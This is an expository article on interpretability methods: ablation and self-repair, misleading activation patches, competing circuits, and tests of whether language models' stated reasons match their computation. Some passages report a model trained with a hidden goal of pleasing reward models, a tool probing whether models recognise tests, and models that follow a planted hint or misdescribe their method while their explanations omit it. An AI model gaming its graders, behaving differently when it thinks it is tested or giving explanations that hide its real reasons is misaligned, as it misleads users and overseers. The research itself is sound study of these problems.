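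Ahmad and colleagues then varied the signal from two name movers in GPT-2 small. Of the ten heads in the indirect object circuit that come in later layers, seven followed the law. All seven were counterweights, including five of the backup name movers. Head 7 in layer 10, one of the negative name movers, had the steepest slope, at −0.89. The next steepest was −0.13.

### Were the opposing components active all along?

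Rushing and Nanda (2024) had instead concluded in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* that compensation is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism. They attributed part of it to layer normalisation, which rescales the remaining signals when one disappears, and part to a few late MLP neurons that stop opposing a head after its removal.

Ahmad and colleagues attribute much of the apparent noise to uncontrolled doses. If the dose varies between prompts and donors, a component with a fixed slope will seem to compensate by a different amount each time. They also found that layer normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response on the true/false task.

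Their results are good evidence against sudden switching in the components they tested. But a negative slope doesn't prove that a component opposed the answer in the clean run. In the example with a gap of 3.5, a backup could switch on gradually, adding 0.7 when half of the head's signal is gone and 1.4 when all of it is. Its contribution would also follow a straight line with a negative slope, although it adds nothing in the clean run. Researchers therefore need to check a component's clean contribution as well as its slope. Wang and colleagues found, for example, that the backup name movers added slightly to the gap when the model ran normally.

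A fixed connection now looks like the best explanation for most of the compensation on the two narrow tasks that Ahmad and colleagues studied. They accept that other components could be inactive until an ablation switches them on, and several mechanisms may still be at work elsewhere. The new account therefore doesn't show that Rushing and Nanda were wrong about compensation in general.

### Graded doses and joint ablation

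Researchers can run the same prompt at graded doses, such as 1, ½, 0, −½ and −1. A backup that switches on suddenly produces a kink, as in the example, where the gap fell to 2.5 at half strength and rose to 2.9 when the head was gone. Calculating the dose for each prompt is worthwhile even in an ordinary ablation, to check that the replacement removed the signal and didn't reverse it. The calculation requires a partner prompt for every clean prompt. With more than two possible answers, the same replacement can be a different dose for each later component, depending on which part of the signal that component reads.

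Joint ablation removes the suspected compensators together with the component under test. *Conditional Co-Ablation* finds candidates by looking for heads whose removal has a larger effect once the main heads are gone. The model's weights can also help identify candidates. Ahmad and colleagues measured how well the core's output weights align with each later component's input weights. The rank correlation between this alignment and the size of the slope was between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. The alignment doesn't show whether a component is a counterweight or a relay.

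One compensating head can mask how strongly another responds. Varying only the two name movers gave a response in the other negative name mover, head 10 in layer 11, that was too curved for a straight line to fit well. That head reads the name movers' signal largely through head 7 in layer 10. Controlling head 7 as well made the response almost straight and nearly four times as steep. A joint ablation also needs a random control of the same size.

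### Dormant pathways

The opposite error is to report that a model uses something it doesn't. This is a particular risk when researchers patch only part of a component's activation. They often choose a direction, which is a weighted combination of the numbers in the activation, and replace only the amount of activation along it. For a direction $v$ of length 1, the patched activation is

$$h' = h + \left(v \cdot h_{\text{donor}} - v \cdot h\right) v$$

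Makelov and colleagues use a tiny network that copies its input $x$ to its output to show what can go wrong. Its three hidden units, $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$, have activations $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is $2h_2 + h_3$. The first unit varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second could affect the output but is dormant, since it is always 0. Only the third carries the input to the output.

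Suppose the clean input is 1 and the donor is 5, and we patch along the direction that combines the first two units equally, $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$:

1. The clean activations are $(1, 0, 1)$ and the donor's are $(5, 0, 5)$.
2. The donor has $4/\sqrt{2}$ more activation along this direction, so the patch adds 2 to each of the first two units.
3. The patched activations are $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$.

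The network now gives the donor's output, as if we had patched the right unit, but the third unit still holds 1. The disconnected unit's value differs between the inputs, and the patch used that difference to activate the dormant unit. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, give a similar example and point out that testing the two parts separately reveals the problem. In our network, patching either of the first two units alone leaves the output at 1.

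Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching it changes the answer in a chosen way. Their target was the position of the names in the indirect object task. They searched the MLP block in layer 8, which seems to contribute little to the task, and the residual stream just after it. These are the falls in the logit gap as a share of the clean gap:

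| What they patched | MLP block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part of it that later computation can read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

For the residual stream, the second row covers the part that the three name movers can read. Removing the disconnected part hardly changes the effect there, so the direction probably carries information that the model uses. In the MLP block, removing the disconnected part eliminates most of the effect, and patching the whole activation slightly strengthens the right answer.

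This kind of error can easily occur in MLP blocks. The layer 8 block computes 3,072 numbers and compresses them into 768, so at least three quarters of the dimensions cannot affect its output. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the block's weights with random numbers, they found a direction with an even stronger effect. The trained direction also worked on new names, objects and sentence templates, so new test data would not have exposed the error.

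Patching along a direction can also give misleading evidence about where a model stores facts. "Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?" reports directions in GPT-2 XL that changed the model's answer to a factual prompt when patched, but stopped working once the part of the direction that has no effect on the output was removed. The paper also shows that the method Meng and colleagues used to edit facts is nearly equivalent to this kind of patching in layers 20 to 35. This could explain why such edits succeed even in layers that don't seem to store the fact.

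### Is this an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call the result an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed distributed alignment search, reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that activations naturally vary in ways that later layers ignore, so a direction with a disconnected part just reflects the network's geometry.

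One argument that the test for an illusion is too strict comes from applying it to the third unit of the tiny network, which everyone agrees is the right direction. The part of this direction that affects the output is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching along it from 5 into 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the right direction looks illusory too.

That figure depends on leaving the remaining part at its reduced length. If we rescale it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, the output is 5, but the misleading direction also gives 5. Without rescaling, the misleading direction gives 2.6, which is closer to 5 than the right direction's output. So the comparison does not identify the right direction in either case. This is because the network has only one output, so the connected part of every direction points the same way. In a real MLP block, with hundreds of outputs, the comparison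 can be more informative.

Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from real models weak. The MLP direction changed only 4.2% of the answers, which they interpret as finding nothing. In the experiments on facts, each direction was trained and tested on a single pair of facts, so training may have produced a direction that only returns the donor's answer.

Makelov and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument in the original paper. They acknowledged that, in the tiny network, a change of coordinates makes the misleading direction look like the natural one. In a real model, however, the same change would mix activations from separate components, such as attention heads and MLP blocks, which tend to do different jobs. They also accepted that an MLP block might contain two strong signals that normally cancel out. But they expected almost any MLP block between two communicating components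 to contain such a misleading direction, and they thought it unlikely that all those blocks take part in the task.

The two groups agree more than their dispute over the word "illusion" suggests. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, intervening on the residual stream changed 70% of the answers, while intervening on the MLP block changed 4%. They concluded that the MLP activations carry hardly any information about name position. The remaining disagreement is partly about the purpose of an explanation. A direction that reliably changes the answer can be useful for controlling a model even if the model doesn't normally use it. But changing the answer this way isn't enough to show that the model relies on the direction in normal operation, whether or not we call the result an illusion.

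### Several circuits can pass the same test

Even if a patch acts through a normal pathway, other circuits may also pass the test. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. It contained 85 different circuits that each reproduced its output perfectly when everything else was removed.

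Each circuit also had many possible interpretations, with an average of about 536 ways to assign logical operations to its units. For example, XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", and the units in a circuit often fitted several such descriptions.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for units that matched its steps. They tried two algorithms and found 159 matches that passed every interchange intervention, with at least one for each algorithm. So even passing every intervention doesn't establish which algorithm a network runs or which units run it.

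The median number of explanations found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation. Training a network on up to four tasks at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Language models are much larger but also perform many more tasks, so we can't infer from these results how many alternatives to expect in one.

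In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in language models. They tested five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on sequences such as "A B C D … A B C", which the model should continue with "D". They varied how common the tokens were in the training data and ran the ACDC search three times per model for each of four frequency bands and a mixed control, which produced 75 circuits.

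Circuits for rare tokens were larger than those for common tokens and contained different connections, but connections found for only one frequency band usually helped on the others too. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches within the same band also returned different circuits that did the same job. The differences between circuits therefore don't show that the models copy rare and common tokens in different ways.

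Bayat Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another. Ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and the tests detected the difference in all six. The result on Pythia still does not rule out very small differences, or differences at particular token positions.

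Incomplete circuits also looked accurate when the test kept, rather than overwrote, connections that the search had not selected. Keeping every outgoing connection from the circuit's components raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points over keeping only the selected ones.

### When comparisons between circuits mislead

Whether two models appear to share a circuit depends on how researchers compare them. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers to predict the next step of short logical proofs. They compared an ordinary model with a sparse version in which 75% of the weights were fixed at zero.

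The two models' circuits overlapped little when compared by groups of connections, sometimes hardly more than by chance. Their ten highest-scoring attention heads overlapped a lot, but largely because of how ties were broken. Many heads had tied scores, and a fixed rule decided which of them made the top ten. A rule that always favours lower-numbered heads, for example, would pick the same heads in both models even if those heads had nothing else in common. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap fell sharply.

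Some structural differences between circuits affected behaviour. On proofs that combined several rules, the models used components that were missing from the circuits for the individual rules. After further training on combined proofs, the models that improved most had the largest share of these components. Removing them from the sparse model lowered its accuracy on combined proofs but mostly preserved its accuracy on single rules. The differences between the Pythia circuits had no comparable effect on behaviour, so a structural difference is worth interpreting only after its effect has been tested.

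A circuit that passes a sufficiency test is one way to produce the behaviour under that test. Researchers can make a stronger claim about connections that recur in most searches, especially if removing them also breaks the behaviour.

### Signs of a misleading result

| Misleading result | Sign in the data | Further test |
|---|---|---|
| A component looks unimportant because others compensate | Its direct contribution to the gap is much larger than the fall after ablation | Remove the likely compensators too, and measure what they contribute in the clean run |
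| A counterweight looks like a backup that switches on | Its contribution rises after ablation, but it was already negative in the clean run | Vary the signal in steps and look for a line or a sudden change |
| An ablation reverses a signal that it should remove | The effect varies widely between prompts or donors, or the answer flips | Calculate the dose for each prompt and repeat the test at the midpoint |
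| General damage looks like reliance | Removing random components has a similar effect | Use matched controls and a donor that predicts a particular answer |
| A patch acts through a dormant pathway | Patching a direction changes the answer, but patching the whole component doesn't | Patch the connected and disconnected parts separately, and repeat the search in the residual stream |
| One of many possible circuits looks like the only mechanism | Repeated searches return different circuits with similar scores | Test each circuit on the other conditions, and keep the connections that most searches find |
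| An incomplete circuit looks accurate | Its score drops when only the selected connections remain | Overwrite every connection outside the circuit |
| Two models seem to share a circuit | The overlap is high for heads but low for connections | Break tied scores at random, and compare the overlap with chance |

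## From a circuit the model uses to a reason for its output

A reliance test can show that disrupting a circuit C moved the logit gap. What people usually want to know is why the model gave its answer, for example that it chose B because a passage in the prompt supports B. To get from the test to a reason R, we need three premises:

1. C carries R, and not merely something that tends to occur along with R.
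2. The output depends on C for this particular input.
3. Disrupting C has more effect than disrupting matched controls.

The third premise fails when any damage of the same size would have a similar effect. In Xu's test on sequences such as the days of the week, for example, damaging random heads caused most of the loss that damaging the circuit did. The other two premises need separate checks, because a large average effect doesn't establish either of them.

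### What the circuit carries

The best check on the first premise is to change the information the circuit is supposed to carry and test whether the answer changes as predicted. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Given "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin", and they wanted to know whether it first identifies the state as Texas. They trained a second network to imitate the model's MLP blocks using features that are easier to interpret, and traced which features influenced which. Then, in the original model, they replaced the features for Texas with features for California taken from a prompt about Oakland, and the answer changed to "Sacramento".

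General damage is unlikely to have produced that answer. Another result suggests that the Texas features meant "Texas" rather than "say Austin". When the researchers suppressed the features for "capital", the features for saying "Austin" weakened, but the Texas features stayed largely the same.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) discusses a tool in which one network describes an activation in English and another rebuilds the activation from that description. The tool's developers used it to look for signs that a model believed it was being tested. When they made prompts more realistic, or pushed the activations towards or away from awareness of being tested, the descriptions changed as expected. Few claims about what an activation carries have such good support. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state tracks the difference between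 tests and real use, but they object that a state representing artificial wording or benchmark formatting would have responded in the same way.

To help separate these features, a researcher could patch from two donors, a test written in natural language and a real request formatted like a benchmark question. If the circuit carries a belief about being tested, only the first donor should have the effect.

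### Whether this answer depended on it

A circuit that matters for most inputs may not explain the model's output on a particular input. For example, the indirect object circuit usually gives the right name on sentences where GPT-2 small gives the wrong one.

Lindsey and colleagues studied a more complicated case, a model with a hidden goal. Other researchers had trained it to seek high scores from reward models, which grade a model's responses during training. Its training data included documents about made-up biases of these reward models, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes and for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. One feature that represents the biases was active in all 100 short conversations that Lindsey and colleagues tried, whatever the subject, so they couldn't tell from its activity which answers it influenced.

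Suppressing the bias features cut the probability that the model would follow a one-line poem with such a verse from about 48% to about 12%. The features mattered less when the model named chocolate as the best ingredient for a soup. Most of the support for "Chocolate" came through routes that bypassed them, apparently a habit the model had learned directly in training. Pushing the features below zero still changed the answer to "vegetables", but this intervention does more than remove their signal. "It wanted to please the grader" is therefore a good explanation for the verse, but it explains the chocolate answer only partially at best.

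### A passage and a hint

Suppose a prompt contains a passage, a question with answers A and B, and a remark from the user: "I think it's B." The model answers B and then explains that the passage supports B. Because the explanation comes after the answer, it can't have influenced it. Researchers measure the gap between B and A, and disrupt a circuit for the passage, a circuit for the hint and a matched control, one at a time. The numbers are invented:

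| Disrupted | Gap left | Fall | Odds of B against A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.4 | – | 11 to 1 |
| Passage circuit | 2.2 | 0.2 | 9 to 1 |
| Hint circuit | 0.3 | 2.1 | 1.3 to 1 |
| Matched control | 2.1 | 0.3 | 8 to 1 |

Disrupting the hint circuit removes seven times as much of the gap as disrupting the control. If the circuit carries the hint, the model relied on the hint for most of its preference for B on this prompt. Disrupting the passage circuit removes slightly less of the gap than disrupting the control, so the test gives no evidence that the passage mattered.

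One control gives little basis for comparison. If 100 control sets leave gaps between 1.9 and 2.3, the result for the hint clearly stands out and the result for the passage doesn't. If the gaps range from 0.2 to 2.4, neither result stands out.

We still don't know whether the circuit carries the user's opinion or responds to any late mention of B. If it carries the opinion, a donor in which the user says "I think it's A" should make the gap negative, and one in which the user says "I haven't looked at B yet" should remove the preference without reversing it. If the second donor leaves the gap at 2.4, the circuit probably carries just the letter.

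The passage could also have been a backup. Researchers can test this by disrupting both circuits together. If the gap stays at 0.3, the passage circuit adds nothing even without the hint. If the gap falls to −1.5, the passage circuit contributed 1.8 to the gap once the model had lost the hint, and the small effect in the table came from compensation.

The test also does not show that the model would have chosen A if the user had said nothing. B is still slightly ahead after the hint circuit is disrupted, and a model with a disrupted circuit may behave differently from an intact model that never saw a hint. Running the prompt without the remark tests this more directly. These numbers are also not evidence of whether the model knew about the hint's influence or meant to hide it.

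### Four combinations

Researchers call an explanation faithful if the stated reason matches what caused the output. This explanation faithfulness is separate from circuit faithfulness, which compares a circuit with the full model. A reason can be stated or not, and the test can show reliance on its circuit or not:

| | The test shows reliance | The test shows no reliance beyond controls |
|---|---|---|
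| **Reason stated** | The evidence supports the explanation, which may still be incomplete | The explanation lacks support, but the test may have missed something |
| **Reason not stated** | The explanation leaves out something that mattered | There is no sign that the explanation left anything out |

Lindsey and colleagues found support for a reason that Claude 3.5 Haiku gave for its answer. They described a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and pain under the ribs, and had the model suggest one more symptom to ask about. It chose visual disturbances and explained that the case strongly suggested preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Suppressing the preeclampsia features changed the suggestion to decreased appetite, which fits the gallbladder and bile duct problems that the model had also represented. The answer therefore depended on the diagnosis that the model gave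 as its reason, though the model also seemed to use other cues in parallel.

In the invented example, the model used the hint but didn't mention it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that researchers too often call such explanations unfaithful when they are only incomplete. A model's computation is spread over many components, so any short account in words has to leave most of it out, but the reasons it does give may still be real.

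The model's reliance on the hint doesn't make "the passage supports B" false, and it doesn't prove that the passage had no influence. It would be false for the model to write "your suggestion didn't affect my answer", but leaving out the suggestion can mislead just as badly. A reader who learns only about the passage will expect the model to give the same answer to someone who offers no opinion.

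### Why a null result is weak evidence

A stated reason may be true even if disrupting its circuit has no effect, because the researcher may have picked the wrong components or positions, or other components may have compensated.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) shows how hard it can be to tell. The study looks at addition in Olmo-3-7B, an open model that can write out its working. Dalton used probes to recover the carries (the 1s carried from one column to the next) from the model's activations, then tried to switch a carry from 0 to 1 or back. Dalton chose problems where this should change exactly one digit of the answer, and counted the switch as a success only if that digit changed as expected and the others stayed the same.

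None of the three methods worked reliably. Adding the probe's direction to the activations didn't control the carry. Dalton tried a trained method related to distributed alignment search on two versions of the model, one from the first stage of post-training (the training that follows the initial training on text) and the final version. On 64 new pairs of problems, it produced the predicted answer 1.6% of the time for the first version and 12.5% for the final one. Replacing the layer 27 activations of the eight tokens just before the relevant column's calculation never produced the predicted answer.

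The results fit each of several explanations. The model may not use the carry information that the probes found. Dalton also suggests that the information may be spread out or stored in a form that these methods can't change cleanly, that the interventions may have been in the wrong place or poorly trained, or that the model may not divide the work into carries at all.

A null result is more informative if the same intervention has a large effect on a prompt where the circuit should matter. In the invented example, researchers could remove the user's remark and disrupt the passage circuit again. If the logit gap then fell from 2.0 to 0.1, they would know that the circuit carries something the model uses to answer from the passage. The small effect on the original prompt would then be better evidence that the model was relying on the hint instead, especially if disrupting both circuits had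 ruled out a backup.

### When the heads that add one are removed

*Function Induction and Task Generalization*, a study of off-by-one addition, gives good support for all three premises. The prompt gives examples such as "1+1=3" and "2+2=5" and ends with "3+3=". The model should answer 7 if it follows the examples and 6 if it uses ordinary arithmetic. With 16 examples in the prompt, Gemma-2 9B gave the off-by-one answer on 86% of problems.

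The researchers identified six attention heads that attend from the last equals sign to the answers in the examples. They hypothesize that earlier heads detect that each answer differs from the one the model predicted, and that these six take the difference and apply it to the new sum. When they replaced the six heads' outputs with outputs from a prompt of ordinary sums, the model went back to ordinary addition on every problem. Replacing six random heads changed very little.

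Every answer switched, so the dependence holds for individual problems as well as on average. The model could still add, so the loss was specific to the extra step. To test what the heads carry, *Function Induction and Task Generalization* adds their outputs to a prompt without addition, such as "2=2" followed by "3=". If a head carries "add one", this should push the model from 3 towards 4. Each head contributed only part of the pattern. For example, one raised the model's score for the next number up, and another raised the scores for all the larger digits. Together with three weaker heads, these heads produced the whole function.

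The explanation "It answered 7 because the examples add one" is therefore well supported, but the heads aren't specific to adding one. Disrupting them also weakened the model's ability to add two, shift multiple-choice answers by one letter and shift letters in a simple cipher. The model kept some of its ability on the last two tasks, so other components must help.

A plausible reason for a model's answers can be wrong even when the answers are often right, as with addition in base 8, where 13 + 35 is 50. A sum that needs no carry looks the same in base 8 and base 10, and the model got 93% of such sums right. When the base-10 answer had to be corrected, the model succeeded 16% of the time if both digits had to change and 14% of the time if only the last digit did. It seems to do ordinary addition and sometimes shift the result, though someone who looked only at overall accuracy might conclude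 that it had worked out the base.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

When Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, the method they found differed from the model's stated reason. They found two parallel routes. One estimates the size of the answer, with features for adding something near 57 and for a sum near 92. The other finds the last digit, using a feature that works like an entry in a memorised table, where a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Combining the estimate with the last digit gives 95.

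When asked how it got the answer, the model said that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This is the method taught in schools, but the trace contained no carrying step. Lindsey and colleagues also traced the answer in the conversation where they asked for the explanation and found the same routes, so a change of prompt doesn't account for the difference between the explanation and the trace.

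The model may have learned to add and to explain addition separately. It would have learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, most of which people wrote about their own methods. It would have learned to add through whatever internal changes made its predictions more accurate. Its explanation therefore doesn't have to match the method it uses.

There is good evidence that the model uses the table feature. It is also active when the model predicts the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which requires adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers swapped it for the feature that adds two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as the table would suggest.

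The evidence that the model doesn't carry is weaker. The trace comes from the imitation network, which reproduces the model imperfectly, and the researchers got satisfying results on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also found several mechanisms at work on almost every prompt, so the trace could have missed one that carries. Part of the model's explanation fits the trace, since the model did combine the 6 and the 9 separately from the tens. We can say that the explanation left out the estimate of the answer's size and described a carrying step for which the researchers found no evidence.

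### Explanations that predict behaviour

Some researchers judge an explanation by whether it helps someone predict what the model will do on related inputs. This test doesn't involve looking inside the model.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this on 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A model might decide whether a patient has heart disease and explain its decision. A second model then predicts what the first will say about a similar patient, once with the explanation and once without it. The similar cases came from the same real datasets and differed in at most two features, such as age or type of chest pain. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

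$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{acc}(\text{with explanation}) - \text{acc}(\text{without})}{1 - \text{acc}(\text{without})}$$

If accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, the gain is 25%, because the explanation fixed a quarter of the errors. Across 7,000 pairs of cases, every model's explanations helped, with gains from 11% to 37%. Some of the remaining errors are unavoidable because models don't always answer the same question in the same way. Qwen3-32B's explanations gave a gain of 36%, but even perfect knowledge of its most likely answers would have given a gain of only 78%.

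Although the explanations improved predictions on average, between 5% and 15% of them led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, and explained that it preferred not to take active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve. Gains were much smaller on moral dilemmas (6%) than on diabetes cases (43%).

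*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) applied the same standard to interpretability tools. Its automated system, CHIVE, looks for odd behaviour in real conversations and edits the prompt to find the cause. For example, Gemma-3-27B misread a function that generates random numbers in 26 of 30 attempts. When CHIVE renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30.

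They then showed another model the conversation and a proposed edit, and asked it to judge whether the edit would change the behaviour. Some of these judges could also use one of three tools that read activations, including sparse autoencoders and the English descriptions that Šekrst and Geld criticise. None of the tools helped. In tests on Gemma with different settings, the tools changed the probability of ranking a true claim above a false one by between −0.012 and +0.004, and no change was distinguishable from zero.

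The tools usually picked up both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but both were already visible in the conversation. The judges needed to know how the two were connected, and the English descriptions included an explicit connection for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. In a post about the results, Karvonen and colleagues conclude that causal claims based on such tools are only suggestive, and that researchers should ideally check them by changing the prompt or the activations. They let the tools read activations but not alter them, because an intervention could come close to running the experiment that the judge had to predict. The result therefore isn't evidence against ablation or patching.

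The two studies reached different results on whether models have special knowledge of themselves. Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations gave gains 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher than those from explanations by other models that had chosen the same answer. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models to predict the effects of prompt edits, and each predicted the other's behaviour as accurately as its own. Both results could be right, because the first study used written explanations from models without special training and the second used trained yes-or-no predictions.

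### How far the two standards conflict

For claims about which parts of a prompt matter, the two standards mostly agree. The explanation "The passage supports B" suggests that a passage supporting A would change the answer. If researchers swap the passage, leave the user's hint in place and still get B, the explanation has predicted wrongly, and the reliance test also counts against it. But if the passage and the hint agree in every related prompt, the explanation will predict well even if the model only follows the hint. The first premise has the same problem, since two things that always occur together can't be told apart.

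The standards can give different results for claims about method. Claude's explanation that it carries the 1 misdescribes how it adds, but a prediction test would never reveal this, because anyone can predict its answers to easy sums with or without the explanation. An explanation can also be true of one answer and predict the next one badly. GPT-5.2 might have relied on a preference for inaction in the first dilemma and on the victims' sex in the second, although the simpler reading is that sex influenced both.

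One way to combine the standards is to predict what happens when researchers intervene inside the model. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) patched activations from a prompt such as "Rome is the capital of" into "Paris is the capital of", and trained an explainer model to say whether the answer would change and to what. A copy of the patched model generally learned to explain it better than a different model did, even a more capable one. Training changes the copy but not the model it describes, so the copy is explaining the model as it was before this training.

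## Testing the reasons that models state

A model can give its reasons before or after its answer. Reasons written first are part of the text the model reads when it answers, so they can affect the answer directly. Reasons written afterwards can't have influenced the answer, but the model may still draw on the real cause when it writes them, or it may take the answer as given and produce a plausible story for it.

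### A hint that explanations leave out

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, tested explanations given after the answer, using a cause known in advance. Multiple-choice questions began with the hint "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (X)", where X was always a wrong option. Over 2,116 questions, the hint made all four models choose X more often than they did without it, but their explanations rarely mentioned it:

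| Model | Rise in the rate of choosing X | Explanations that mention the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.3 points | 1.75% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.8 points | 0.43% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 points | 6.43% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 29.7 points | 1.37% |

These explanations leave out a hint that mattered, but we can't tell from the omission how the model produced them. The model may ignore the hint when it explains itself, or use the hint without mentioning it.

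To find out, Eftekharizadeh examined the run in which the model writes its explanation. The prompt contained the hint, the question and the answer X, followed by "Why did you choose (X)? Because". In a second version, the hint named another wrong option, Y, while the answer stayed X. The difference between the two versions gives a scale for measuring interventions:

$$\Delta = \frac{(p^{*} - p_X) \cdot u}{(p_Y - p_X) \cdot u} \qquad u = \log p_Y - \log p_X$$

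Here $p_X$ and $p_Y$ are the model's next-token probabilities under the two hints, and $p^{*}$ denotes those probabilities after a researcher intervenes on the first version. A score of 0 means the intervention did not move the prediction towards the second version, and a score of 1 means it moved the prediction as far as changing the hint does.

### Three kinds of evidence and their controls

Researchers commonly offer three kinds of evidence that a model uses some piece of information. Eftekharizadeh paired each with a control for an explanation in which the content of the hint plays no part:

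| Evidence | Rival explanation | Control |
|---|---|---|
| A few components carry most of the effect | Those components matter for writing any text | Random components of the same type from the same layers |
| Patching activations from the answering run changes the explanation | Any foreign activation would change it | A donor whose hint names a different option |
| A direction in the activations encodes which option the hint named | The information is there but unused | A direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels |

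The first kind had worked well for the answer. In an earlier experiment with a differently worded hint, 24 of Qwen3-1.7B's 476 components carried 91% of the hint's effect on the answer, 2.85 times as much as random components did. For the explanation, that ratio was only 1.85, and the ratio of the effect to its spread was about 0.5. Both ratios fell short of the required 2, so the measurement was too noisy to identify a circuit.

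Patching from the answering run moved the explanation by 0.194 when the donor had the same hint and by 0.189 when it had the other one, so which option the hint named made almost no difference. Part of the effect came from misalignment, which put activations from the hint onto words of the question. After Eftekharizadeh corrected this with a neutral sentence of the same length as the hint, the difference between the donors was −0.0017, with an interval from −0.041 to 0.022. A donor that recommended a non-existent option had ten times the effect of one that recommended a real option.

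These two tests used small development samples. The third was also run on new questions in all four models. For each question, Eftekharizadeh subtracted the activation under hint X from the activation under hint Y, which cancels what the question contributes. From many such differences, one can estimate what each option letter adds, and therefore the direction from X to Y. On new questions, the estimates accounted for 94% to 97% of the variation in these differences.

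The test then erased the activation's component along this direction, or replaced that component with its value under the other hint. The effect passed only if it was clearly different from zero and a control direction reproduced less than half of it, even at the upper end of a 95% interval.

### The scrambled direction

Three models failed in different ways. In Qwen3-1.7B, the direction had no measurable effect on the explanation. In Qwen3-8B, one effect was statistically detectable but about 0.01% as large as the effect of changing the hint.

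Erasing the direction in Llama-3.2-3B moved the explanation 0.28% as much as changing the hint did, the largest effect in the study. A direction fitted to scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of that effect, with edits of about the same size. In all three repetitions, erasing the original direction had a larger effect than erasing a random direction with similar statistics, so a researcher who had used only the random control might have reported a success.

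However, the scrambled labels may be too strict a control. The scrambled direction is still a weighted sum of differences between real hints, so erasing it can also remove some information about which option the hint named. That could account for part of the 61% to 76%. The test was whether the effect was specific to the direction from X to Y, and the result still shows that it was not.

Llama-3.2-1B passed when the test replaced the component instead of erasing it. Replacing it had 0.047% of the effect of changing the hint, and the scrambled direction reproduced only 16% to 23% of that effect. However, the real direction changed the activations about three times as much as the scrambled one and twelve times as much as the random one. If effects grow in proportion to the size of the edit, a scrambled edit of equal size would have reproduced roughly 40% to 65% of the effect, and the model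 would probably have failed.

The pass has a second weakness, which affects every result in the study. Changing the hint from X to Y also changes whether the expert agrees with the answer the model is explaining. A model that registers only whether the expert agrees with its answer could pass without tracking which option the expert named. Eftekharizadeh reports the pass alongside both problems and did not adjust the rule afterwards.

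### Why failure means "not established"

Eftekharizadeh concludes from the failures that use of the hint is "not established", which is weaker than saying that the model doesn't use it. Each intervention on a direction changed one token position in one layer, the one where the hint was easiest to decode. That tends to be an early layer, whether or not later computation uses the information there. The hint stayed in the prompt, so the model could still read it by other routes. The model could also store the information in a form that no single direction captures.

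Changing the hint must have some influence on the explanation, because the test's scale depends on the shift in prediction that the change causes. The study could not show that this influence passes through the activations it changed. It also could not show much about the wording of explanations, because 97% to 99.6% of the generated texts in a typical run stayed exactly the same.

The design also fixes the answer at X even when the model would have resisted the hint. In those cases, the model is justifying an answer it didn't choose. Qwen3-8B mentioned the hint in 16.7% of these explanations, compared with 3.1% when it had followed the hint. The internal tests pooled both kinds of cases, so their results only partly reflect how a model explains its own choices.

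### Scoring explanations with patching

Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, had already used patching to score explanations that a model gives after its answer. They swapped words in the prompt so that the right answer changed, then restored clean activations one token and layer at a time to map how much each location contributed to the original answer. They made a second map for the explanation, averaging over its tokens, and took the cosine similarity between the two maps. A score of 1 means the answer and the explanation depend on the same locations in the same proportions, and a score of 0 means the maps are unrelated.

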